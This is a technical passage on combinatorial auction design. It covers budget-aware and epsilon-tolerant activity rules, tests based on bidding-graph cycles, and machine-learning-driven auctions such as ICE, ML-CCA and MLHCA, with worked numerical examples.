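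Harsha and colleagues favour the budget-aware rule unless the auctioneer has good reason to think that no bidder has a budget, because they think obstructing an honest bidder is worse than letting some inconsistent bids through. Ausubel and Baranov suggested much the same compromise in 2014, with a rule that allows for budgets but otherwise requires full consistency. An auctioneer could also apply different rules to different bidders, but a bidder without a budget might then claim to have one.

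### Simulated auctions with tight budgets

Harsha and colleagues simulated the clock-proxy auction, the forerunner of the CCA, to compare the budget-aware rule with the pairwise rule. They report results from 20 simulated auctions for each of five distributions of bidders' values, taken from earlier research on combinatorial auctions. The auctions had 20 to 32 items and, on average, 18 to 34 bidders. Every bidder's budget was the same fraction of her value for her favourite package.

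The simulated bidders bid straightforwardly. In each clock round, they asked for the most profitable package that they could afford and that the activity rule allowed. In the final stage, they reported their true values or, under the pairwise rule, values as close to the truth as possible.

That adjustment was necessary because the rules can reject a budget-limited bidder's true values in the final stage even after accepting all her clock bids. Harsha and colleagues describe a bidder with a budget of 100 who values A at 125 and B at 110. She asks for A at prices (80, 75) and for B at (110, 100), when she can no longer afford A. The pairwise rule accepts the switch because A's price rose by 30 and B's by 25. But her last bid implies that she values A at most 10 above B, and the true difference is 15. If she reports 110 for B, she can report at most 120 for A. Multiplying the allowed profit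 by 1.05, one of the settings in the simulations, raises this limit only to 120.5.

Budgets also make efficiency harder to measure. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 and has a budget of 4, while another values it at 8 and has a budget of 6. Total value is highest if the first bidder gets the item, but the second can outbid her. Harsha and colleagues therefore count each winner's value only up to her budget and compare the sum with the highest sum any allocation could reach. They measure revenue against the same maximum.

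The budget-aware rule improved efficiency by an average of 3.8 percent and revenue by 9.4 percent when budgets were low, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives the same figure for efficiency but 7.8 percent for revenue. The gains varied widely between distributions. In one, efficiency improved by as much as 13.2 percent and revenue by 20.3 percent. In another, called "arbitrary", the difference was not statistically significant even at low budgets.

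The gains shrank as budgets grew. A sixth distribution produced identical results under both rules, because its bidders each valued at most about three packages. On the conventional measure, which counts values in full, the budget-aware rule did slightly worse in two of the other five distributions.

These numbers measure the losses caused by the pairwise rule when everyone bids as honestly as the rules allow. They don't include any losses from bidders who exploit the looser, budget-aware rule by pretending to have a budget. The simulations also don't separate the effect of allowing for budgets from the effect of checking whole records instead of pairs, since the budget-aware rule does both.

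### Bidding above a budget

The budget-aware rule assumes that a bidder never asks for a package whose clock price exceeds her budget. But winners in a CCA usually pay less than they bid, so a bidder can sometimes bid above her budget in the clock rounds without risking a payment she can't afford.

Janssen and colleagues show this with four identical units and three bidders. Bidder 1 values one unit at 5.9 and two at 12, and she has a budget of 9. When the price reaches 4 per unit, she and bidder 2 ask for two units each, and bidder 3 has just dropped from two units to one. At the next price of 5, two units cost 10, which exceeds her budget.

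Suppose she asks for them anyway and the clock stops there, with each rival asking for one unit. The caps on final bids then limit what she can pay. Bidder 3 gave up his second unit at a price of 4, so he can add at most 4 for it, and bidder 2 can add at most 5. Her Vickrey payment therefore can't exceed 4 + 5 = 9. Janssen and colleagues check the other ways the auction could continue and find that she never has to pay more than her budget. She can therefore keep bidding truthfully, and if her rivals have the values in the example and bid truthfully too, she pays 7.5 for two units.

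To work this out, she has to know how much her rivals asked for. In Austria's 2013 auction, the regulator disclosed nothing about demand at the start of the clock phase, so bidders could not have made this calculation then. Disclosure helps bidders with budgets, but it also helps bidders who want to collude or raise their rivals' payments.

In a sealed Vickrey auction, the same bidder has no such information and no dominant strategy. She should bid her whole budget of 9 for two units, but any bid from 2.9 to 5.9 for one unit could turn out to be best. At 2.9, her bids for one and two units differ by 6.1, as her true values do, and 5.9 is her true value for one unit.

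| Her bid for one unit | Result against one set of rivals | Result against another set |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | wins two units, profit 4.5 | wins nothing |
| 5.9 | wins one unit, profit 2.9 | wins one unit, profit 0.4 |

Both bids are truthful in some sense, so an auctioneer could not enforce truthful bidding here even if he knew her values.

The decision is just as hard in the clock rounds when a bidder can't rule out paying more than her budget. In another example from Janssen and colleagues, a bidder with a budget of 23 wants two blocks of spectrum in one band and one in another, a package worth 45 to her. When she would first ask for the package, it costs 25, and her rivals could make her pay that much.

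If she asks for cheaper packages instead, the clock runs two rounds longer than it would without her budget limit. She wins one block in each band, worth 30.5 to her, and pays 7, for a profit of 23.5. Alternatively, she can leave the clock rounds and bid her entire budget of 23 for her preferred package in the final sealed round. If her rivals bid truthfully, she wins it for 11 and makes a profit of 34, but if they bid otherwise, she may win nothing. Dropping out would hide her demand, which activity rules are meant to discourage, but she would do it only because of her limited budget.

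### Bidders who learn during the auction

The other assumption, that values stay fixed, is also doubtful for spectrum. A licence's value depends on things such as future demand for mobile data, which affects every telephone company and which each must estimate. An item has a common value if it is worth the same to all bidders but none of them knows exactly how much. In that case, a rival's bid is evidence of what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder revises her estimates as the auction goes on.

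Harsha and colleagues reply that even a strong rule allows for learning, because a bidder who changes her mind between rounds can still have a rationalisable set of bids.

Suppose a bidder thinks that A is worth 12 and B is worth 10, and bids for A when both cost 3. After seeing her rivals' bids, she raises her estimate of B to 11.5. At prices (5, 4), B would earn her 7.5 and A only 7, so she switches to B. With her original estimates, she would have stayed with A. The auctioneer accepts the switch because A's price has risen by 2 and B's by only 1. Both of her bids therefore fit any valuation in which A is worth between 0 and 1 more than B.

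The reply fails when the new estimates contradict what her earlier bids implied. Suppose she decides instead that B is worth 15, and prices move to (4, 6). B would earn her 9 and A 8, so she wants to switch to B. The auctioneer rejects the bid because B's price has risen by 3 and A's by only 1. Her earlier choice of A at equal prices implied that A was worth at least as much as B, which she no longer believes.

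The rule is likely to reject truthful bids when bidders learn from one another's demand. If rivals compete hard for B because they value it highly, a bidder may conclude that B is worth more than she thought, but their competition also raises B's price, and the rule then forbids her to switch from A to B. The same problem arises if rivals abandon A and she lowers her own estimate of its value, because A's price stalls while B's keeps rising. Information from other sources, such as a report from her own engineers, need not coincide with such price changes, so the rule is less likely to stop her from acting on it.

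A bidder may also revise all her estimates at once. Raising them all by the same amount keeps her consistent with her earlier choices among packages, but raising them proportionally can make her truthful bids conflict with those choices. Suppose she values one unit at 10 and two at 16, and asks for one unit at a price of 7. She then learns that demand for mobile data will be stronger than expected, and raises both values by half, to 15 and 24. At a price of 8, two units would earn her 8 and one unit would earn her 7, but the law of demand forbids her to ask for more units after the price has risen. If she has already dropped out, she can't return at higher prices, even if her estimates have risen.

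Vickrey payments don't solve the problem either, because they make truthful reporting a dominant strategy only if values are private. With common values, a bidder who reports her best estimate may regret it once she sees the others' reports.

An auctioneer can't exempt honest learners from the rule, because their bids may be identical to those of a bidder who is hiding her interest. A bidder who asks for A, waits while B's price rises, and then switches to B may have learned during the auction that B is valuable, or may have known it from the start. Harsha and colleagues give learning as one reason an auctioneer might start with a strong rule and then relax it.

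## Rules that tolerate small inconsistencies

A rule that allows for budgets doesn't help a bidder who has revised her estimates or made a small mistake. Boodaghians and Vetta propose a rule that accepts any bidding record close enough to being rationalisable, whatever the cause of the inconsistency. The auctioneer chooses how close the record must be.

### Explaining bids to within ε

Boodaghians and Vetta call v an ε-approximate valuation if, for every bid x_t at prices p_t and every other package y,

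v(x_t) − p_t·x_t ≥ v(y) − p_t·y − ε

In each round, the bidder may choose a package whose profit is at most ε below that of her most profitable package. The tolerance ε is an amount of money, and with ε = 0 the condition describes straightforward bidding. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, use the same definition for consumers. They interpret it as "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

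An ε-approximate valuation exists exactly when every cycle in the bidding graph has an average arc length of at least −ε. Suppose first that such a valuation exists. Rearranging the definition shows that the arc from x_s to x_t has length at least v(x_t) − v(x_s) − ε. Around a cycle of m arcs the values cancel, so the total length is at least −mε and the average is at least −ε.

For the other direction, add ε to the length of every arc. A cycle of m arcs becomes mε longer, so no cycle is negative any more and shortest paths exist. If d(x) is the distance to x from any starting package in the record, then

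d(x_t) ≤ d(x_s) + p_s·(x_t − x_s) + ε

This is the definition again, with distances as values.

The three bids that pass in pairs and fail together, (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2), have one negative cycle. It has three arcs and a total length of −1, so the smallest tolerance that admits the record is 1/3. With this tolerance, values of 7/3, 8/3 and 2 fit the bids and give these profits:

| Prices and choice | Profit from (2, 0) | Profit from (1, 2) | Profit from (0, 2) |
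|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), chose (2, 0) | 7/3 | 8/3 | 2 |
| (1, 0), chose (1, 2) | 1/3 | 5/3 | 2 |
| (1, 1), chose (0, 2) | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Each choice falls short of the best one by 1/3. Other valuations could shift error from one bid to another, but they can't reduce the total. Lanier and colleagues prove that the smallest total profit forgone in a record, over all valuations, equals the largest money pump. Here the money pump is 1, because the three packages cost 3 as chosen and 2 in the cheapest order.

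The average can also be positive. The bidder who chose A at prices (3, 3) and B at (6, 3) has a two-arc cycle with a total length of 3, so the average is 1.5. If A is worth 1.5 more to her than B, then each time she chose the item whose value minus price was higher by 1.5. Boodaghians and Vetta suggest using this margin to measure confidence in the valuation.

### Finding the worst cycle

Boodaghians and Vetta find the cycle with the lowest average using an algorithm that Richard Karp published in 1978. Let T be the number of packages in the record, and pick one of them as a starting point. For each package x and each number j from 0 to T, the algorithm computes F_j(x), the length of the shortest walk to x with exactly j arcs. A walk with T arcs must visit some package twice, so it contains a cycle. The lowest average is the minimum over all x of

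the largest value of (F_T(x) − F_j(x)) / (T − j), for j from 0 to T − 1

where the algorithm ignores any j for which no such walk exists.

In the three-bid record, we can start every walk from (2, 0). The shortest walk back to (2, 0) has length 0 with no arcs, 0 with two arcs and −1 with three. The two ratios are −1/3 and −1, and the larger is −1/3. The same calculation gives 0 for walks that end at (1, 2) and 1 for walks that end at (0, 2), so the lowest average is −1/3. The number of steps grows with the cube of T, as it does for the exact test.

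A linear program gives the same answer by treating ε as an unknown and minimising it. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, ran one on the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 four-week periods. No household's record was exactly consistent with quasi-linear utility. The smallest tolerance that explained a household's purchases averaged $31.96 per period, or about 15 percent of average spending, and ranged from $5.73 to $156.42. Bidders might need a smaller tolerance, because households store food and so buy more in some periods than they eat, and because bidding teams may be more careful than shoppers. Still, the figures suggest that a tolerance might have to be fairly large to accommodate real behaviour.

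### The lowest and highest valuations that fit

Boodaghians and Vetta show that even an inconsistent bidding record has a lowest valuation that fits it, if the tolerance ε is large enough. They require each package to be worth at least what the bidder offered for it. To compute the lowest valuation, they add ε to the length of every arc in the graph, then add an exit node and an arc to it from each package, with length equal to minus the bid on that package. The package's lowest possible value is the negative of the length of the shortest path from it to the exit.

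In the example, with ε = 1/3:

- She bid 2 for (0, 2), so it is worth at least 2.
- She chose (1, 2) when it cost 1 more than (0, 2), so it is worth at least 1 − 1/3 more than (0, 2), or 8/3.
- She chose (2, 0) when everything was free, so it is worth at least as much as (1, 2) minus 1/3, or 7/3.

Every path to the exit is a chain of this kind, and any valuation that fits must satisfy all of these chains. The shortest path gives the strictest chain, and the values it produces satisfy all the others.

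To find a highest valuation, the auctioneer again needs an upper limit on the value of at least one package. This limit can come from his own estimate or from the bidder's decision to drop out. Suppose she drops out at prices (2, 2), where the package (2, 0) costs 4. If the auctioneer takes her decision as exact, (2, 0) is worth at most 4. He adds an entrance to the graph, with an arc of length 4 to (2, 0) and similar arcs to any other packages whose values have known upper limits. The lengths of the shortest paths from the entrance are the highest values, which are 4, 13/3 and 11/3.

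Limits that are too low can contradict the bids. If the auctioneer believed that (2, 0) was worth at most 2, the highest value for (0, 2) would be 5/3, but the bidder offered 2 for it. No valuation would then fit both her bids and his estimate, and he would have to raise ε or drop the estimate.

At the smallest possible tolerance, the worst cycle fixes the differences between the values of its packages. A larger tolerance lets these differences vary within a range. Allen and Rehbeck show that each choice in a chain of comparisons adds the tolerance, ε, to the chain's bound. In the three-bid record, the extra value of (1, 2) over (2, 0) is exactly 1/3 when ε is 1/3, between 0 and 1/2 when ε is 1/2, and between −1 and 1 when ε is 1. In the last case, the auctioneer can't tell which package the bidder prefers.

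### The relaxed rule

As an activity rule, the condition requires that for any m bids in the record, in any order,

p_1·(x_2 − x_1) + p_2·(x_3 − x_2) + … + p_m·(x_1 − x_m) ≥ −mε

For two bids, the rule becomes (p_t − p_s)·(x_t − x_s) ≤ 2ε. Boodaghians and Vetta prove that a record satisfies the rule for every m exactly when some ε-approximate valuation explains every bid in it. They let the auctioneer choose ε during the auction.

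In the dead-end example with three items, the bid for item 3 completed a cycle of three arcs with a total length of −3, so a tolerance of 1 allows the bid. The relaxed rule then lets the bidder ask for any of the three items in the next round.

The relaxed rule, like the full-consistency rule, never creates dead ends. The proof is the same, except that it uses an ε-approximate valuation instead of an exact one.

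Honest bidders who fail the exact test need very different tolerances. The bidder who learned that B was worth 15, and wanted to switch to it after its price had risen 2 more than A's, needs an ε of 1. The bidder with a budget of $5,200 violated the pairwise condition by 700, so she needs an ε of 350, although her second bid was only $2,700. A budget-aware rule would accept her bids without allowing everyone else the same tolerance.

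### Checking only short cycles

Boodaghians and Vetta expect some resistance to the full set of constraints, since even the pairwise rule often confuses bidders. They consider a rule that checks only cycles of at most k + 1 bids, which is the pairwise rule when k = 1. If all these cycles have non-negative length, every longer cycle still has an average arc length of at least −ℓ/k, where ℓ is the largest absolute arc length.

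To prove the bound, let C be a cycle of m arcs, with m greater than k + 1, and consider any stretch of k consecutive arcs in C. Adding the arc from the end of the stretch back to its start completes a cycle of k + 1 arcs, which has nonnegative length under the rule. The added arc has length at most ℓ, so the stretch has length at least −ℓ. There are m such stretches, one starting at each package, and together they contain every arc of C exactly k times. So k times the length of C is at least −mℓ, and dividing by km gives the bound.

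This bound is the best possible in terms of ℓ. Suppose k + 2 packages form a ring, each arc from one package to the next has length −ℓ/k, and every other arc has length ℓ. A cycle of at most k + 1 arcs contains at least one arc of length ℓ and at most k negative arcs, so its total length is at least zero and it passes. The cycle around the full ring has an average arc length of −ℓ/k.

Boodaghians and Vetta state this example for graphs, but rising clock prices can produce it too. For k = 1, suppose a bidder asks for A, B and C in turn.

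| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 11 | A |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 11 | B |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 14 | C |

Every pair of bids just passes. But in each round, the next item in the cycle A → B → C → A was 1 cheaper than the one she chose. The arcs in this cycle have an average length of −1, and no arc is longer than 1.

### Largest arc or largest bid?

Boodaghians and Vetta also state a version of the bound for the relaxed rule. They claim that if every cycle of at most k + 1 bids averages at least −ε, then some valuation explains the whole record to within b/k + ε, where b is the largest amount the bidder ever bid. *Two Measures of the Degree of Consumer Rationality via Graph Properties* (Boodaghians, 2016) repeats the claim with the same proof, which has two gaps.

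Adding ε to every arc turns the relaxed condition into the ordinary one, but it can also lengthen the longest arc by ε. The resulting tolerance is ε + (ℓ + ε)/k, but the proof drops the term ε/k. In terms of arc lengths, that term is necessary. Suppose k = 2, ε = 1, and four packages form a ring with arcs of −3 around it and 3 everywhere else. Every cycle of two or three arcs averages at least −1, so the record passes. The ring averages −3, which is below −(ℓ/k + ε) = −2.5.

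The proof also assumes that no arc is longer than the largest bid, b. An arc's length is the cost of another package minus her bid, which can exceed b if a package she has given up keeps getting more expensive. Suppose she bids for seven items in turn, and each item costs 0 before the round in which she bids for it, 1 in that round and 3 afterwards. An arc to a later item has length −1, and an arc to an earlier one has length 2. Every cycle of two or three arcs passes with no tolerance, since it has at least one arc of length 2 and at most two of length −1. The cycle through all seven items in order has length −6 + 2 = −4, an average of about −0.57 per arc. Under the claim, with b = 1 and k = 2, no average could be below −0.5.

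For any k, a longer record of the same kind, with a suitably higher final price, brings the average arbitrarily close to −b. The average can never fall below −b because no package has a negative price.

The claim does hold if, whenever she bids, none of the packages in her record costs more than b. In that case it can even be strengthened. Suppose a long cycle averages −μ, and let c be the average amount she bid for its packages. The arcs that complete the stretches of k arcs now average at most b − c, so kμ ≤ b − c + (k + 1)ε. Prices can't be negative, so μ ≤ c. Adding the two inequalities gives

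μ ≤ b/(k + 1) + ε

An auctioneer who can't rule out rising prices on abandoned packages should use the arc-length version, with its extra term.

### From consistent bids to total value

Boodaghians and Vetta sketch how a tolerance for each bidder could give a guarantee for the whole auction. Suppose the auction ends with supply equal to demand, and each of the n bidders has a record that some ε-approximate valuation explains. Adding up the inequalities at the final prices, as for the final cap in a CCA, shows that under those valuations no other division of the items is worth over nε more than the final one.

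This guarantee applies to expressed values. Extending it to real values requires a limit δ on how far any bidder's real value for a package can be from her expressed value. With n bidders, the total real value of the allocation is then within n(ε + 2δ) of the best possible. With five bidders, an ε of 1 and a δ of 3, the loss is at most 35.

δ can't be calculated from the bidding record. A bidder who values A at 8 but always bids as if it were worth 3 has an ε of zero and a δ of at least 5. The guarantee therefore assumes that bidders are roughly truthful, which is what the activity rule was meant to ensure. If a bidder's real valuation fits her record to within ε, the lowest valuation that fits gives a lower bound on the value of what she wins, but it doesn't show how much more value another allocation would have created.

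The sketch also assumes that the expressed valuations satisfy the substitutes condition, under which an auction with item prices is known to reach market-clearing prices. A bidder's lowest valuation may violate this condition even if her real valuation satisfies it. If she values A and B at 5 each and asks only for the pair, her lowest valuation assigns no value to either item alone, which makes the items complements.

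Weakening the substitutes condition can greatly reduce the total value that item prices achieve. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2015), in *On Welfare Approximation and Stable Pricing*, study item prices at which buyers can all take their favourite packages without conflict. With substitutes, such prices can achieve the highest total value. If valuations are only submodular, meaning that an item adds less to a larger package, the highest total value can exceed what such prices achieve by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of items, even with two buyers. *When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (2016) notes that little earlier work had examined whether welfare guarantees still hold under small departures from their assumptions.

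### Amounts, percentages and deleted bids

A fixed ε constrains small bidders less than large ones. A tolerance of $5 million hardly loosens the rule for a company bidding $1 billion. But the rule does not constrain a bidder whose bids never exceed $5 million at all, because no cycle can average less than the negative of her largest bid.

The Afriat efficiency index, an older measure for consumers with budgets, uses proportions. A purchase of x counts as evidence against y only if y would have cost at most a fraction λ of what the consumer spent. The index is the highest λ, up to 1, at which the remaining evidence contains no contradiction. In the earlier money-pump example, the consumer spent 5 each time and the other package cost 4, so her index is 0.8. In the bidding graph, both arcs have length −1 and the smallest ε is 1. Measuring prices in cents would multiply ε by 100 but leave the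 index at 0.8.

Boodaghians and Vetta suggest a version for quasi-linear bidders that compares profits instead of spending. The auctioneer computes profits from the lowest fitting valuation and deletes every arc to a package whose profit exceeds λ times that of the chosen one. This version can't detect inconsistency. At λ = 1, the only arcs left are those that the valuation satisfies exactly, and these never form a negative cycle, so every record, however inconsistent, would have an index of at least 1.

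Dividing the money pump by total spending works better. Lanier and colleagues show that this ratio is a form of Afriat's index in which all the purchases count as one. The ratio is 2/10, or 20 percent, for the consumer above and 1/3 for the three-bid record.

An auctioneer could also count how many bids must be deleted to make the rest consistent. Deleting any one of the three bids is enough. Auctions that let bidders withdraw a few bids tolerate inconsistency in this way. For consumers with budgets, Boodaghians shows that finding the smallest number of purchases to delete is tractable with two goods but NP-hard with three or more.

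### What a larger tolerance lets through

The auctioneer can't limit the tolerance to honest mistakes. Suppose the bidder who wants licence A parks on ten rural licences while A costs 20. If the rural prices don't move, the relaxed rule lets her switch to A as long as it costs no more than 20 + 2ε. She can therefore wait until A costs 30 if ε is 5, or 50 if ε is 15. At the larger tolerance, the rule no longer stops the parking it was meant to prevent.

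When the units are identical, Allen and Rehbeck's results imply that demand can increase by at most 2ε divided by the rise in price. With an ε of 10, a bidder may add 20 units after the price has risen by 1, but only one unit after it has risen by 20. The rule compares each bid with the bidder's own bids in every earlier round, so it restricts her more the longer she conceals her demand.

A bidder can still gain by briefly departing from truthful bidding. Under the exact rule, a bidder who cuts her demand to end the auction at a low price can't raise it again after the price has gone up. With a tolerance of 10, she can cut her demand from 20 units to 10 at a price of 11, then return to 20 units at a price of 12 if the clock hasn't stopped.

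If the final caps of a CCA allowed the same tolerance, the last clock allocation would be less protected, because another allocation could beat it by up to ε for each bidder. In the clock rounds, an ε of 350 would have admitted the bidder with a limited budget, but it would also let another bidder hide her interest in a licence while its price rose by $700 more than the price of the package she was parked on.

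## Auctions that question bidders to narrow down their values

No matter how strictly an auctioneer tests a bidder's choices, those choices may reveal almost nothing about her values for many packages. The auctioneer can instead ask about the values directly and apply revealed preference to the answers. *ICE* (Lubin, Juda and colleagues, 2008) describes an exchange that works this way. In an exchange, unlike an auction with one seller, each participant may buy, sell or do both. For example, an airline could offer to give up a morning landing slot if it gets two evening ones.

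### Bounds instead of bids

In ICE (iterative combinatorial exchange), each bidder first states lower and upper bounds on her value for every trade that interests her. At the start of each round, the exchange picks a provisional valuation for each bidder within her bounds and finds the best trade under those valuations. It then announces this provisional trade, along with item prices that make it as close as possible to every bidder's favourite.

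Each bidder must now tighten her bounds until she can show either that the provisional trade is within a tolerance δ of her most profitable trade at these prices, or that another trade is her most profitable and beats the provisional one by more than δ. Her claim must hold for every valuation between her bounds.

In an example from Lubin and colleagues, A costs 3, B costs 4 and δ is 2. The provisional trade gives A to a bidder who wants only one of the two items. Her bounds on value are 2 to 8 for A and 4 to 8 for B, so her profit could be as low as −1 on A and as high as 4 on B. She fails the rule because the gap of 5 is more than δ. What she can honestly do to meet the rule depends on her values.

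- If A is worth 3 to her and B is worth 5, she can lower her upper bound on B to 5. B then earns her at most 1, which is within 2 of −1, so she passes with A.
- If A is worth 3 and B is worth 8, no honest bounds can bring the gap below 4. She has to show that she prefers B, for example by lowering her upper bound on A to 3 and raising her lower bound on B to 7. B then earns her at least 3 and A at most 0.

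If she does neither, the exchange can cut her upper bounds to current prices, or to her lower bounds where those are higher. She can't offer more later, like a bidder who has dropped out of a clock auction. Because bounds only tighten, some valuation always fits everything she has stated. But a bidder who learns during the auction that B is worth 10 can't raise her upper bound.

This rule can stall when no item prices support the best trade, because every bidder may satisfy it without changing her bounds. A second rule therefore applies to the largest profit a bidder might be missing under the provisional trade. She must reduce it by a set amount, or prove that her values rule out such a reduction and turn to the next largest. In the first case above, she might be missing 1 − (−1) = 2. Raising her lower bound on A from 2 to 3 reduces this to 1.

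### Stopping before the values are known

An auction can often identify the best allocation long before anyone's exact values are known. In the Vickrey example, bidder 1 values A at 8, bidder 2 values B at 7 and bidder 3 values the pair at 10. Suppose they have revealed only that A is worth at least 6, B at least 5 and the pair at most 11. Selling the items separately to bidders 1 and 2 is then worth at least 11, and selling the pair to bidder 3 is worth at most 11, so the auction can choose the winners without asking more questions. Calculating the payments requires more information, because bidder 1's Vickrey payment is bidder 3's value for the pair minus bidder 2's value for B, and the bounds leave both values uncertain.

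Lubin and colleagues prove that the exchange can get arbitrarily close to the highest total value if every bidder keeps her true values inside her bounds and the reduction required by the second rule shrinks towards zero. Prices sometimes give a quicker proof that a provisional trade is close to optimal. If the trade is within δ of every bidder's favourite at those prices, its total value is within nδ of the best possible for n bidders.

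The simulations covered ten exchanges, each with 8 bidders and 100 items of 20 types. On average, the exchange found the efficient trade after about seven rounds, with about 62 percent of bidders' potential value still undefined. Settling the payments reduced this to 56 percent. The first rule did most to tighten the bounds, and the second mattered mainly in later rounds. The simulated bidders revealed as little as the rules allowed, but their bounds always contained their true values.

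### Fitting a valuation to a bidder's choices

A value query asks a bidder what a package is worth to her, while a demand query asks which package she wants at given prices, as every clock round does. Bidders usually find demand queries easier, so Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, keep the CCA's demand queries but change how the prices are chosen. Their auction, ML-CCA, fits a model of each bidder's valuation to her past answers and uses the models to set the next prices.

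Each model is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. Its design ensures that the empty package is worth zero and that adding items never lowers a package's value. A demand answer supplies one inequality for every package the bidder didn't choose, since her choice must have been at least as profitable. There are too many packages to check one by one, so the program finds only the package the model predicts she would choose at those prices. If she chose a different one, the program adds the difference in predicted profit between the two packages to a penalty, then adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. The total penalty is zero exactly when the model satisfies all the inequalities.

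For the bidder who chose A at prices (3, 3) and B at (6, 3), a model that assigns values of 10 to A and 5 to B predicts A both times. The first prediction is right. In the second round, these values imply a profit of 4 from A and 2 from B, so the penalty is 2. It falls to zero once the model's value for A is at most 3 above its value for B. The penalty for an answer is the profit she would have forgone under the fitted valuation, which is the quantity that ε limits in the relaxed activity rule.

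Values of 9 and 7 give no penalty, just like her real values of 8 and 6. In a simulated spectrum auction, the network for a national bidder estimated her values for the packages she had asked for almost perfectly, apart from a roughly constant error. That error doesn't matter for choosing prices, which requires only differences in value.

The program searches for the prices that minimize the sum of the revenue from selling every item and each bidder's highest predicted profit. If market-clearing item prices exist, they minimize this sum, and the minimum equals the highest possible total value. In the Vickrey example, with correct models, the sum at prices of 3 each is 6 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 19. At 5 each it is 10 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 15, which is the value of the best allocation. During the search, the program raises the prices of items with predicted excess demand and lowers those of items predicted to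 go unsold. It announces prices only when the search is over, and they may be lower than in the previous round.

### Adding questions about value

Better prices can't reveal the value of a package that a bidder would never choose at any item prices. In Baranov's example, the best allocation gives a bidder two units, but she only ever asks for one or three. Even if she reports her true values for one and three, the best allocation the auctioneer can find gives her all three, for a total value of 40 instead of the possible 43. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues prove in *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) that this kind of loss can come arbitrarily close to half the possible value, however many demand queries the auctioneer uses.

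In their auction, MLHCA, bidders therefore answer 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries. For most of the value queries, the program finds the allocation with the highest predicted total value, and each bidder reports her value for the package she would get in it.

The first value query asks each bidder to value the package she would win based on her demand answers alone. This is needed because a demand answer shows only that a package is worth at least its price, while a value answer gives its full value. If a bidder asked for a package worth 100 when it cost 10, and another package then got a value answer of 20, the auctioneer would wrongly prefer the second. When Soumalias and colleagues left this query out in their most realistic test, efficiency fell by 7.3 percentage points, and the auction needed 20 value queries to recover.

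They compared three designs on simulated spectrum auctions, with 100 queries per bidder. The table shows what percentage of the highest possible value each design lost on average.

| Simulated setting | CCA clock rounds | ML-CCA | MLHCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies (GSVM) | 9.60 | 1.77 | 0.00 |
| Local synergies (LSVM) | 17.44 | 8.36 | 0.04 |
| Single region (SRVM) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
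| Many regions, modelled on Canada's 2014 auction (MRVM) | 7.53 | 6.94 | 4.81 |

Learned prices alone helped a lot in the first two settings but only slightly in the Canadian one, where item prices never clear the market. In three of the four settings, MLHCA needed 40 demand queries followed by two value queries to beat the result ML-CCA reached after 100 queries.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the new designs because the CCA column leaves out the final sealed round. In the 2023 tests, bidders in one version of the CCA also reported their true values for every package they had asked for and for the 100 packages that were most profitable at the final prices. The losses fell to at most 0.24 percent in the first three settings and to 6.8 percent in the Canadian one. Soumalias and colleagues consider such thorough final bidding very unrealistic. MLHCA's main advantage in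 the simpler settings is therefore that it requires much less of bidders, while in the Canadian setting it also finds better allocations.

Other designs change how bidders answer. *iMLCA* (2020) lets them answer value queries with a range, as in ICE. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) has bidders describe their preferences in ordinary language to a proxy built on a large language model. The most promising version of this design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many queries as a classical learning method. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) fits valuations to past choices in markets whose participants both produce and use energy.

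### Prices chosen for what they reveal

An auctioneer who chooses the prices most likely to clear the market now may learn little if they fail. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) shows this with one item and two bidders, whose values are (2, 1), (4, 3) or (6, 5) with probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 percent. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values.

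An earlier method that looks one round ahead starts at a price of 5, which works 40 percent of the time. If it fails, neither bidder wants the item, and both remaining cases are still possible. The method then tries 3 and, if that fails, 1, taking 1.85 rounds on average. Starting at about 3.5 works only 35 percent of the time, but when it fails, the answers reveal the bidders' values. If neither wants the item, the values are (2, 1), and if both do, they are (6, 5). The auction therefore always ends by the second round and takes 1.65 rounds on average.

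Paul Tosta and colleagues prove that choosing the price most likely to work can take arbitrarily many times more rounds than necessary. Their program, FastCombo, learned the better opening price by trial and error on simulated auctions. On larger test auctions, it chose prices 300 to 900 times faster than the earlier method, not counting training time. But among auctions that all the compared methods cleared, the earlier method used fewer rounds on average in three of four settings. FastCombo handles only single-minded bidders whose desired packages the auctioneer already knows.

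### What the designs prove about incentives

The simulations of ICE, ML-CCA, MLHCA and FastCombo all assume that bidders answer truthfully, as do the CCA results used for comparison. The simulations therefore measure how well each design finds information that bidders are willing to give. In their 2023 work, Soumalias and colleagues treat incentives as a separate problem and expect an auctioneer to add suitable activity and payment rules.

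ICE can't charge Vickrey payments because the exchange might then run at a loss. Suppose two bidders create 9 in value by trading, and neither can trade without the other. Each one's Vickrey profit is the whole 9, for a total of 18, so somebody else would have to supply the extra 9. ICE gives each of them 4.5 instead, so a bidder can gain by understating the trade's value to her. Lubin and colleagues point out that with a single seller, Vickrey payments could make truthful bidding an ex post equilibrium. The auctioneer would then have to keep questioning bidders until the bounds on their values determined the payments as well as the allocation.

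Another problem with learned auctions is that a bidder's answers can affect which questions her rivals get. In the Vickrey example, bidder 1 pays 3 because bidder 3 values the pair at 10. If bidder 1's answers kept the auctioneer from asking bidder 3 about the pair, the others' highest known total without her would be bidder 2's 7, and she would pay nothing.

*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), which describes an earlier design based on value queries, proves that truthful answers are an ex post equilibrium under Vickrey payments if two assumptions hold:

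- When the others are truthful, a bidder's answers don't affect the total value that the auctioneer finds for them without her.
- When everyone is truthful, the auction finds an efficient allocation.

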